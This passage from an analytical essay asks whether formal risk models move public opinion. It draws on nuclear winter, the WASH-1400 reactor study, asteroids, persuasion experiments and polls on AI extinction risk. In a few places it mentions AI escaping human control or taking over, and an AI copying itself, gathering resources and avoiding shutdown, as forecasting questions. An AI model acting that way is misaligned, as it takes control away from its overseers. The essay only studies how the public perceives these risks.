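Before the journal published the findings, Sagan hired a public relations firm and described them on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the country. Three weeks later, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, Powell (2023) collected polls in which Americans answered the same question before and after.

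| 1983 | Event | Worried "a lot" about nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| June | | 51% |
| 1 September | A Soviet fighter shoots down a Korean airliner | |
| Late September | | 59% |
| 30 October | Sagan describes nuclear winter in *Parade* | |
| 20 November | ABC broadcasts *The Day After* | |
| Early December | | 60% |

Worry rose after the Soviet Union shot down the airliner but barely changed after a frightening model and film. The film's effect seems to have been small even on the night it aired. *Before and after the day after*, a study based on national telephone surveys, found that watching it did not transform people's views of nuclear war or armaments.

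Powell suggests that people were already too worried to become much more worried. They may also have thought there was little they could do. An American who read about the ozone layer could switch from an aerosol deodorant to a roll-on, whereas Sagan suggested in his article that readers write to Ronald Reagan and Yuri Andropov.

Other polls leave more room for an effect. In early December, 18 per cent of Americans named nuclear war or a related issue as the country's main problem, twice the average for the year, though 52 per cent named the economy. The issue may therefore have become more salient even though worry did not increase. But Soviet negotiators had walked out of arms talks in late November, so the model and the film were not the only possible causes. The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53 per cent in 1982 to 63 per cent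 in 1985. Nuclear winter could explain some of that rise, because it made the aftermath look worse without making war look more likely.

Sagan also hoped to influence governments, and many people think he succeeded. According to Retro Report, in February 1985 Reagan cited "a great many reputable scientists" who said a nuclear war would "wipe out the Earth as we know it". Retro Report also quotes the physicist Frank von Hippel as saying that Gorbachev had testified that the theory had affected him.

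The dates make it doubtful that Sagan's article on nuclear winter turned Reagan against nuclear war. In April 1982, eighteen months before the article, he was under pressure from the freeze campaign and said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He saw *The Day After* at a private screening in October 1983, also before the article, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". When he cited nuclear winter, he did so to defend the missile shield he had announced in March 1983.

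The theory's influence on Gorbachev is harder to judge. Soviet officials publicly called it proven, which suited their demands for arms control. American intelligence analysts admitted in December 1984 that Soviet leaders' private views "are not known", according to The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, considers the fear of nuclear disaster an important reason for Gorbachev's disarmament policy, but Gorbachev could have feared nuclear war without believing in nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory significantly affected either side's arms reductions. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, although Sagan wanted to cut arsenals below the threshold for a nuclear winter, which he put somewhere between 500 and 2,000.

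### An experiment on nuclear winter

By 2023 most people had forgotten the theory or never heard of it. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) tested how learning about it affects people's views on responding to a nuclear attack. He recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States through an online polling company. Half of each group answered questions about nuclear winter, then spent a minute looking at two graphics. These showed how soot causes famine and gave death tolls from a recent modelling study, with a note that scientists disagree about the scale. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and said how strongly they would support various responses.

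| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |

Ingram describes these drops of three or four people in every hundred as falls of 16 and 13 per cent, which makes them sound larger. He also calls all his results statistically significant, but a standard test doesn't support that for the overall change in either country alone. For the two countries combined, the figure fell from 21 to 17.7 per cent. If the graphics had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about once in forty experiments, so the graphics probably did have a small effect.

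The number of supporters fell by 30 among American Democrats, whose party then held the White House, and rose slightly among all other Americans, for a net fall of 27 among Americans overall. Ingram doesn't explain how he divided people into groups, and an uneven split could produce this pattern. Another possible explanation is that the information worked mainly on people who trusted the government in power, but one small experiment isn't enough to tell.

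The experiment can't isolate the effect of a model either. People who saw the graphics had also just estimated how many would die from blast, radiation and starvation, and a vivid story about famine with no modelling behind it might have moved them just as much. Ingram also measured support for a policy, and someone might oppose a nuclear strike more strongly after seeing the graphics without thinking nuclear war any more likely.

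### A low number that did not reassure

The nuclear power industry's experts, by contrast, had a formal model, which indicated that the danger was tiny. In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had directed. His team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They multiplied the probabilities along each path to calculate the chance of each outcome.

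The team estimated the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none. For 100 reactors, the study's summary gave a yearly chance of one in a million that an accident would kill 1,000 people or more, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

The multiplication is accurate only if the failures assumed to be independent really are. Suppose a cooling pump and its backup each fail once in every 100 times operators need them. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 times. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 1,000. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cable insulation. The fire disabled many safety systems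 at once.

A review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that Rasmussen's method was an advance but that his team had greatly understated the uncertainty. The panel could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. It also criticised the summary, the only part most people would read, as a poor description of the report. The comparison with meteorites, for example, counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later deaths from cancer. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

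Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but some 140,000 people left their homes. Rasmussen's team had used its model to warn of this kind of accident, but its headline risk estimate had already lost its authority. The team had found that small leaks and human error were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on.

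In 1975, about three in five Americans told pollsters that they wanted more nuclear plants. Opposition grew over the next few years and jumped after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and by the early 1980s opponents outnumbered supporters. The Reactor Safety Study failed to prevent this, partly because people dread radiation more than familiar dangers that kill more people, and partly because the Atomic Energy Commission, which started the study in 1972, had the job of promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it.

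The record since suggests the critics were right to want wider margins of error. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate there should have been about one meltdown. There have been five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima. The comparison is rough because his team studied two American reactors and not the Soviet design at Chernobyl.

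WASH-1400 clearly shows that a formal model isn't enough to convince the public. This is awkward for Cowen, who expects a published model to make a claim more credible. WASH-1400 gave critics something precise to attack, which Cowen considers the purpose of a model, but the public lost trust as they attacked it.

### Asteroids: belief without worry

In January 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated in *Nature* that there was a one-in-10,000 chance that an asteroid or comet about two kilometres wide would hit the Earth in the next century and kill a large fraction of humanity. If such an impact happens once in a million years and kills a quarter of the population, each person has a one-in-four-million chance of dying that way in any year, or about one in 50,000 over a lifetime. After allowing for impacts of other sizes, Chapman and Morrison put an American's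 lifetime risk at about one in 20,000, similar to the risk of dying in a plane crash.

Congress asked NASA to study the asteroid threat in 1990, and in 1992 a NASA panel proposed a network of search telescopes, but Congress didn't fund it. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth. While the fragments were still falling, a House committee voted to require NASA to plan a catalogue of large asteroids. NASA adopted the goal in 1998 of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years, and met it a couple of years late.

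The comet hardly changed the calculated risk, so it worked as a focusing event for a danger that experts had already measured. The model still influenced what the government did. Asteroids over a kilometre or so accounted for most of the danger it calculated, so NASA looked for those first. That fits the political claim quite well and resembles the ozone case, where a model influenced the contents of a treaty. The search was also cheap, at a few million dollars a year in its early stages, and nobody had to give anything up for it.

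Public concern played little part. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent of Americans called watching for asteroids a top priority for NASA, more than for any other task on the list. These people believe in the risk and support the policy, but they worry and think very little about asteroids, and they do not choose a president over the issue.

In early 2025 people had a reason to pay attention to asteroids. Astronomers had found one about 60 metres wide, 2024 YR4, that might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It was big enough to destroy a city but far too small to threaten humanity. On 18 February NASA put the chance of an impact at 3.1 per cent, the highest it had ever recorded for an asteroid of that size, but six days later NASA had lowered the figure to 0.004 per cent.

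The estimated chance of a collision rose and then suddenly fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid could be in 2032, not because astronomers had made a mistake. At first they could place it only somewhere along a long strip of space that included the Earth, which is nearly 13,000 kilometres across. If the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere along a strip 1.3 million kilometres long, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still inside, the chance is about 3 per cent. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. An asteroid that will pass fairly close therefore often looks more dangerous shortly before astronomers can rule out a collision.

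The agencies followed rules they had agreed in advance. Once the probability passed 1 per cent in late January, an international network of observatories issued a formal warning, and space agencies began to discuss what a mission to deflect the asteroid would need. Astronomers got emergency time on the James Webb Space Telescope. Newspapers wrote about a "city killer" and reported each new percentage, while many people online made jokes. There was no panic and no movement demanding action, but the danger vanished within weeks, so we can't know whether a movement would have formed.

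The estimated chance of an asteroid impact peaked at 3 per cent, almost the same as the median AI expert's estimate of human extinction from AI by 2100. Astronomers anywhere could rerun the model behind the asteroid figure, and a few nights of observation were enough to replace that figure. No comparable observation could lower the AI figure in a week. The asteroid estimate deserved much more trust for this reason, but it didn't worry the public much more than the AI estimate did.

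### Risks that experts handled first

In some cases experts decided how to handle a possible catastrophe before the public had heard of it. Scouras and colleagues recall that early in the atomic bomb project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, soon calculated that it would not.

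The physicists compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot gas would lose as radiation. If the gas always loses energy faster than it gains it, the fire dies out. In 1946, a year after the first test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin reported that losses were larger at every temperature. Even in the worst case, at a temperature far higher than a bomb could produce in air, losses were about 1.6 times the gains. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

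This may be the best example of governments relying on a formal predictive model of extinction, and it worked because the question was purely physical. Ordinary people had no say, though they would all have died if the model had been wrong. Weapons physicists did make serious mistakes. They expected the 1954 bomb that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon* to yield about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react, but it did, and the bomb yielded 15.

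In the 1970s, by contrast, biologists restricted their own research without a predictive model or an accident to point to. They had learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued official guidelines in 1976.

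Here a government agency acted without a model, so the case counts against the political claim. But the precaution was easy to take, because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and the pause lasted less than a year. Later tests showed that the danger was much smaller than Berg's group had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules.

The wider public joined the argument only after Asilomar. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, to investigate. The panel had no model to consult. It questioned scientists on both sides for months and then recommended that the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

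## Experiments on what changes people's minds

The Cambridge panel heard months of testimony from both sides, so nobody can tell which part of it persuaded the residents. Experiments can separate such influences by randomly dividing people into groups and showing each group something different. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from what they saw. The main weakness is that most of these experiments measure the immediate effect of a few minutes' reading on people who are paid to answer surveys.

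### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters both put nuclear power first. Risk experts put it twentieth and put motor vehicles first. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity or technology killed in a year, much more so than the lay groups' rankings did. The lay groups knew that nuclear power killed very few people in a normal year, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the difference.

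Slovic's team also asked people to rate each hazard on other qualities, which fell into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that they cannot control, did not choose and think could kill many people at once. They find hazards unfamiliar if they are new, invisible or poorly understood by science. Dread predicted better than unfamiliarity how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

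Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated the survey online nearly forty years later and found much the same clusters. But the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the strongest correlations come from averaging many people's ratings of each hazard, which hides how much individuals disagree. Dread and unfamiliarity explain much less of why one person worries about nuclear power and another does not. Asking people whether they dread something is also close to asking whether it worries them, so part of the correlation comes from the overlap between the questions.

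An AI that escapes human control would score high on both qualities, so Slovic's work suggests that people could fear it without any calculation. Asteroids don't fit this pattern well, because few people worry about them even though nobody chooses to be hit by one and an impact could kill billions.

### Whether statistics weaken sympathy

A well-known set of experiments seemed to show that numbers can make people care less. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 159 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to fight hunger in Africa. People who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave $2.38 on average. Those who also read statistics about the famine gave $1.43, and those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. In a further experiment, people who had just done arithmetic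 problems gave less to the girl than people who had just answered questions about their feelings.

This finding has not replicated. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, which found an effect of zero. Another team tested 2,003 Americans and failed to reproduce a related result, that people give more to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. The original experiment had only about 53 people in each group, so its large differences may have been luck. There is therefore no good evidence that statistics put people off, or that adding a model to a frightening story about AI would weaken it. These experiments also measured generosity, which is different from belief in a danger.

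### Telling people that scientists agree

Research on climate messages has used much larger samples. Much of it tests the gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), people underestimate how many scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Correcting them makes them more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, and those changes increase their support for action. Most people are supposed to use the shortcut that if experts agree, they are probably right. On this view, the public doesn't need to look at a climate model as long as it hears that the experts who have looked at one agree.

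Earlier surveys supported the idea by finding that people who saw more agreement among scientists also wanted more action. But wanting action might itself lead people to see more agreement, so van der Linden's team tested the idea experimentally in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues ran the broadest test since then, reported in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). They told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.

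They reported the effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. The last column converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. If the message had no effect, that chance would be 50 per cent.

| Outcome | d | How often the person who saw the message scores higher |
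|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | 63% |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51% |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | About 50% |

People who received the message learned what scientists think about climate change, but their own views hardly changed, and the effect on worry was small enough to be due to chance. Adding that 88 per cent of experts consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

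A defender of the gateway model can reply that an effect is bound to weaken at each step from one belief to the next. If a fifth of each change carries over, a d of 0.47 for perceived agreement becomes about 0.09 for belief and 0.02 for support. The experiment does not rule out an effect of 0.02, since a good chance of detecting one would require nearly 80,000 people. But an effect that small would matter only if the message reached a great many people or they heard it repeatedly.

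The message worked better on people who had not heard it before and on those who distrusted climate scientists. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to tell the public what AI researchers think, since fewer people have heard their views. However, AI researchers disagree too widely about extinction for a message to report 97 per cent agreement, so an honest one could say only that many of them take the danger seriously. AI enthusiasts can also use this method. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific agreement increased support for beneficial uses of AI.

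Other kinds of climate message have done little better. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) reports a test of 11 methods suggested by experts, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer to people's own lives strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 per cent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. Making people feel bad about the climate raised their willingness to share information by 12.1 per cent. No method got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. The methods worked mostly on people who were not sceptical to begin with.

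*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) found that telling people their own carbon footprint did not change what they did, though environmental agencies often encourage people to calculate it.

### Longer conversations and personal stories

Evidence may matter more than these results suggest, because most of the messages were very short. People can change their beliefs a good deal when they discuss them at length. In the experiments behind *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory talked about it with an AI system, and researchers varied the system's instructions to find out what made it persuasive. When it could offer only facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, belief fell by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. Halving the conversation's length made no detectable difference, and neither did warning people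 that the AI would try to change their minds. Forbidding the AI from using evidence or reasoned counterarguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect.

This is the best experimental support for Cowen's hope that people respond to careful reasoning. However, an AI talking to someone who doubts the moon landings can cite plenty of facts from detailed records. The facts that would settle whether humans would lose control of a far more capable AI don't exist yet.

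Writing a story about a risk can also increase support for measures against it, at least on some subjects. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write about a disaster as if it had happened to them. In one experiment, with 894 Americans, participants who imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their own day felt that the risk was closer to them (by 0.38 standard deviations) and gave more support to measures against it (by 0.54) than those who read an expert's account of such an attack. The other experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. The stories made the risk feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36), but support for funding rose by only 0.16 and was not statistically distinguishable from that of people who had written about something unrelated.

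A danger can therefore start to feel personal without changing what people want the government to do. Ashkinaze and colleagues think satellite security divided people less along political lines. In the funding experiment, the stories also changed attitudes mainly among people who knew little about the issue. Neither experiment was about AI risk or included a statistical forecast for comparison.

### Arguments and headlines about AI

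The few tests on AI extinction mostly come from groups that are worried about it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes polls of about 570 Americans in 2024, most of whom took part in one large round. People estimated the probability that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or take away most of its power. They then read one of eleven arguments and estimated it again.

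In the large round, 20 per cent of people raised their estimate of AI risk, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent did not change it. Estimates rose by only about 1.3 per cent on average. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and only 7 raised it. Short arguments for AI risk therefore had little effect by themselves, and equally short counterarguments were enough to reverse it.

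One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to making music. People found it more compelling than most of the real arguments. Their starting estimates depended on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button. Many evidently had no settled probability in mind, so small changes in such estimates mean little.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, had the worst effect on people's estimates. A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The text gave 5 per cent as an example of what experts believe, but participants had started with a median of 11 per cent and an average of 24 per cent. Someone who had guessed 24 per cent might well find 5 per cent reassuring. With about 45 people per argument, the result could be due to chance, but anyone hoping to alarm the public with a respectable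 model should take it as a warning. If the model's answer is lower than people's guesses, it could lower their estimates even while making the danger seem more real.

Newspaper articles and television clips appeared to change minds more. For *AI x risk in the news*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, showed each of seven items to 50 Americans in April 2023. Average estimates of the risk of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* raised estimates most. Another *Time* article, which the Observatory's director co-wrote, was one of the two items that raised them least. Items from outlets that people trusted tended to raise awareness more, which fits the idea that people take cues from elites, but the items also differed in content and length.

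There was no comparison group, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect. People who have just read an article about AI killing everyone can guess why they are being asked the same question again, and may change their answers to fit. Surveys taken before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 had the same problem. Nate Soares, co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made his case for 13 minutes and then answered a physicist's objections and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from about 51 to 57 per cent. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs by 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

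Most of this audience already thought the danger was high before the talk, so we can learn little from it about the general public. But its arguments raised estimates without a formal model, and newcomers' estimates changed most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. The arguments may have persuaded the better-informed experts, or worried people may be more likely to read them.

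*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger study, with the comparison group that these tests lacked. It describes three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, read about AI's benefits, or read nothing. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or six to seven per cent of the scale's range.

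Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now. They found no consistent sign that it does. People rated present harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. The headlines' effect on beliefs about catastrophe was modest but fairly solid, since it appeared in two of the experiments. It is harder to interpret because the question mixed what AI could do with what it probably would do. When the researchers used a ten-point scale instead, the effect was weak enough to be due to chance.

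### What makes people want to act

Believing that AI could be catastrophic does not necessarily lead people to sign a petition about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most likely to make them act. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

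This method shows which messages people prefer but not whether any of them works. A ranking of 18 messages has a first and a last place whether all of them would persuade people or none would. Nobody checked whether participants later signed or wrote anything. The ranking would still help a campaigner choose between leaflets, but it does not show that people are indifferent to existential risk.

Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that the result occurs because reminders of death make people defensive. This explanation is doubtful, because a large project that repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death in many laboratories did not find the effect. Their other explanation, that people engage more easily with dangers they can relate to their own lives, fits the research on personal stories better.

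Focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closest to comparing the effect of expert warnings with that of an incident. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious, describes two rounds in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face hack, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that dangers which had sounded like science fiction now seemed plausible.

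People who expect a warning shot would predict this result, and it shows that an incident may persuade people who distrust the messenger. But Engagious does not say how many people took part, and it tested the two scripts on different people without assigning them at random. It also rewrote other parts of the script between the tests. The July groups supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so even a large change in belief might not have affected their support for regulation much.

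### Forecasters who argued for months

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, months of forecasting and discussion barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, even though professional forecasters should be among the people most open to numbers and careful argument. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams in which the two groups had to answer each other.

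The organisers wondered whether people had not engaged with each other enough. In 2023 they recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, most of them superforecasters, and paid them to spend eight weeks on that disagreement. The results, published in 2024, were much the same. The worried group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

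The organisers also asked which events before 2030 would bring the two groups together. The best candidate was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but that question accounted for only about a twentieth of the disagreement. The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a severe collapse in human wellbeing over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the worried group put it at 40 per cent. Both expected very powerful AI eventually. They disagreed mainly about how fast the world changes, how well people adapt to danger, and which side has to prove its case.

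Cowen could take this as support, since two groups argued in words for months and made no progress, as he says happens when nobody writes down a model. But it is not clear that a model would have helped, because the forecasters already knew roughly which assumptions divided them, and no available data could show who was right.

Some of their shorter-term predictions can now be checked. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, that was more than a decade earlier than a 2021 forecast on Metaculus. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress on other tests, the superforecasters by more.

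A reader who trusted the two groups equally before the Olympiad result should afterwards give the experts' general view of AI progress about a 79 per cent chance of being the better one, because the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely. But the result is evidence about how fast AI improves, not about whether it will kill everyone. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, people who feared extinction more had not been more accurate overall than people who feared it less.

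### The missing experiment

No published experiment has measured how seeing a formal predictive model of AI risk affects the public, or compared its effect with those of a bare probability, a story and an expert's warning. The nearest equivalent is Ingram's test of nuclear winter graphics, but it could not isolate the model's effect. This lack of evidence matters more now that, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people have learned that AI researchers put the risk at 10 or 20 per cent.

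A good experiment would not be hard to run. It could assign people at random to seven groups:

| Group | What people see |
|---|---|
| Comparison | An article about AI and music |
| Bare probability | A researcher's estimate of 5 per cent, without reasons |
| Expert's word | A well-known scientist's warning, without a number |
| Story | A detailed account of how AI could take over |
| Model | Carlsmith's six steps, with sliders for changing each probability |
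| Story and model | The same account, followed by the sliders |
| Story and mention | The same account, with a note that researchers have modelled the risk |

If people need a model before they believe in the danger, the story and the expert's warning should have no effect without one. If a model merely helps, people who see both the story and the model's sliders should end up more convinced than those who see only the story. The last group, who are only told of a model, would test titotal's suspicion about *AI 2027* that a model can reassure readers who never open it. If mentioning a model persuaded people as much as the sliders did, they would be responding to the model's authority rather than to anything they had inspected.

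The experimenters should also vary the model's answer. Some people could start with sliders set to give 0.6 per cent, others 5 or 20 per cent. Otherwise a model that lowered people's estimates because its number was below their guess would look like a failure, even if it had convinced them that the danger was real. Afterwards, the experimenters should ask separately about belief, concern, priority and policy support, then repeat the questions a month later.

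The experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or 11,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited almost that many. It would be impossible to find as many economists or officials, but a smaller sample of them would still be useful, because Cowen's claim is more plausible for them than for the public. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed the reasons Americans gave for rejecting the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. The most common, at 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. The people who gave this reason were not asking for a better forecast, though one might change some of their minds.

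Climate models probably reached most people through scientists who trusted the models and then spoke to reporters and politicians. Even this experiment would not test that route, but researchers could do so by giving the model to a random half of a group of science journalists and comparing what the two halves then wrote.

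## How public concern about AI rose, 2014 to 2026

In the second week of September 2026, an insider at an AI company issued a warning about AI, and a colleague added a frightening number. Several of the industry's chief executives supported the warning, and the US president flatly denied it. No earlier warning about AI had drawn so much attention, but people had been giving such warnings for twelve years, and nearly half of Americans had told pollsters as early as 2023 that they were concerned.

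### Twelve years of warnings

In 2014 Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that people might be unable to control a machine far more capable than themselves. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

The warnings came faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A month later Hinton and many others called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wanted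 it and scientists broadly agreed it could be safe.

Two pollsters, Pew Research Center and YouGov, repeated a question often enough to show how opinion changed over this period. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives six years of answers. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). It has asked several times since, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* and YouGov (2025) give later results.

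| Date | Pew: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| December 2022 to summer 2023 | 38%, then 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| Late 2024 | | 36% |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

The only big rise in Pew's figure came between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. Millions of people tried a chatbot in those months, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both came out, so the timing doesn't show how much using AI or hearing the warnings contributed. The figure has hardly moved since. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the rise from 50 to 52 per cent could be due to chance. Pew's question also covers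 worries about jobs or cheating at school.

Concern about extinction from AI fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 36 per cent in late 2024, although AI systems improved a great deal and well-known scientists kept warning about them. Part of the fall may come from the first survey, in which YouGov had just asked the same people about a pause. That question mentioned the open letter, which may have made them more worried than usual. Even in April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did.

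The rise of six percentage points in the spring of 2025 came around the time of *AI 2027*, but it represents about 16 million American adults, many times the number who visited the site in its first weeks. The share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society had also begun to rise earlier, from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 40 per cent in March 2025, a month before the scenario came out. It reached 47 per cent in June.

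In 2023, a month before Cowen complained that he could find no model, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI would end the human race. This counts against the descriptive claim that the public waits for a model. A defender of the claim could count Carlsmith's six steps as a model, but then Cowen's complaint was mistaken. A better defence is that the poll answers don't mean much. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is nearly impossible might still call themselves "somewhat concerned" because it would be so terrible.

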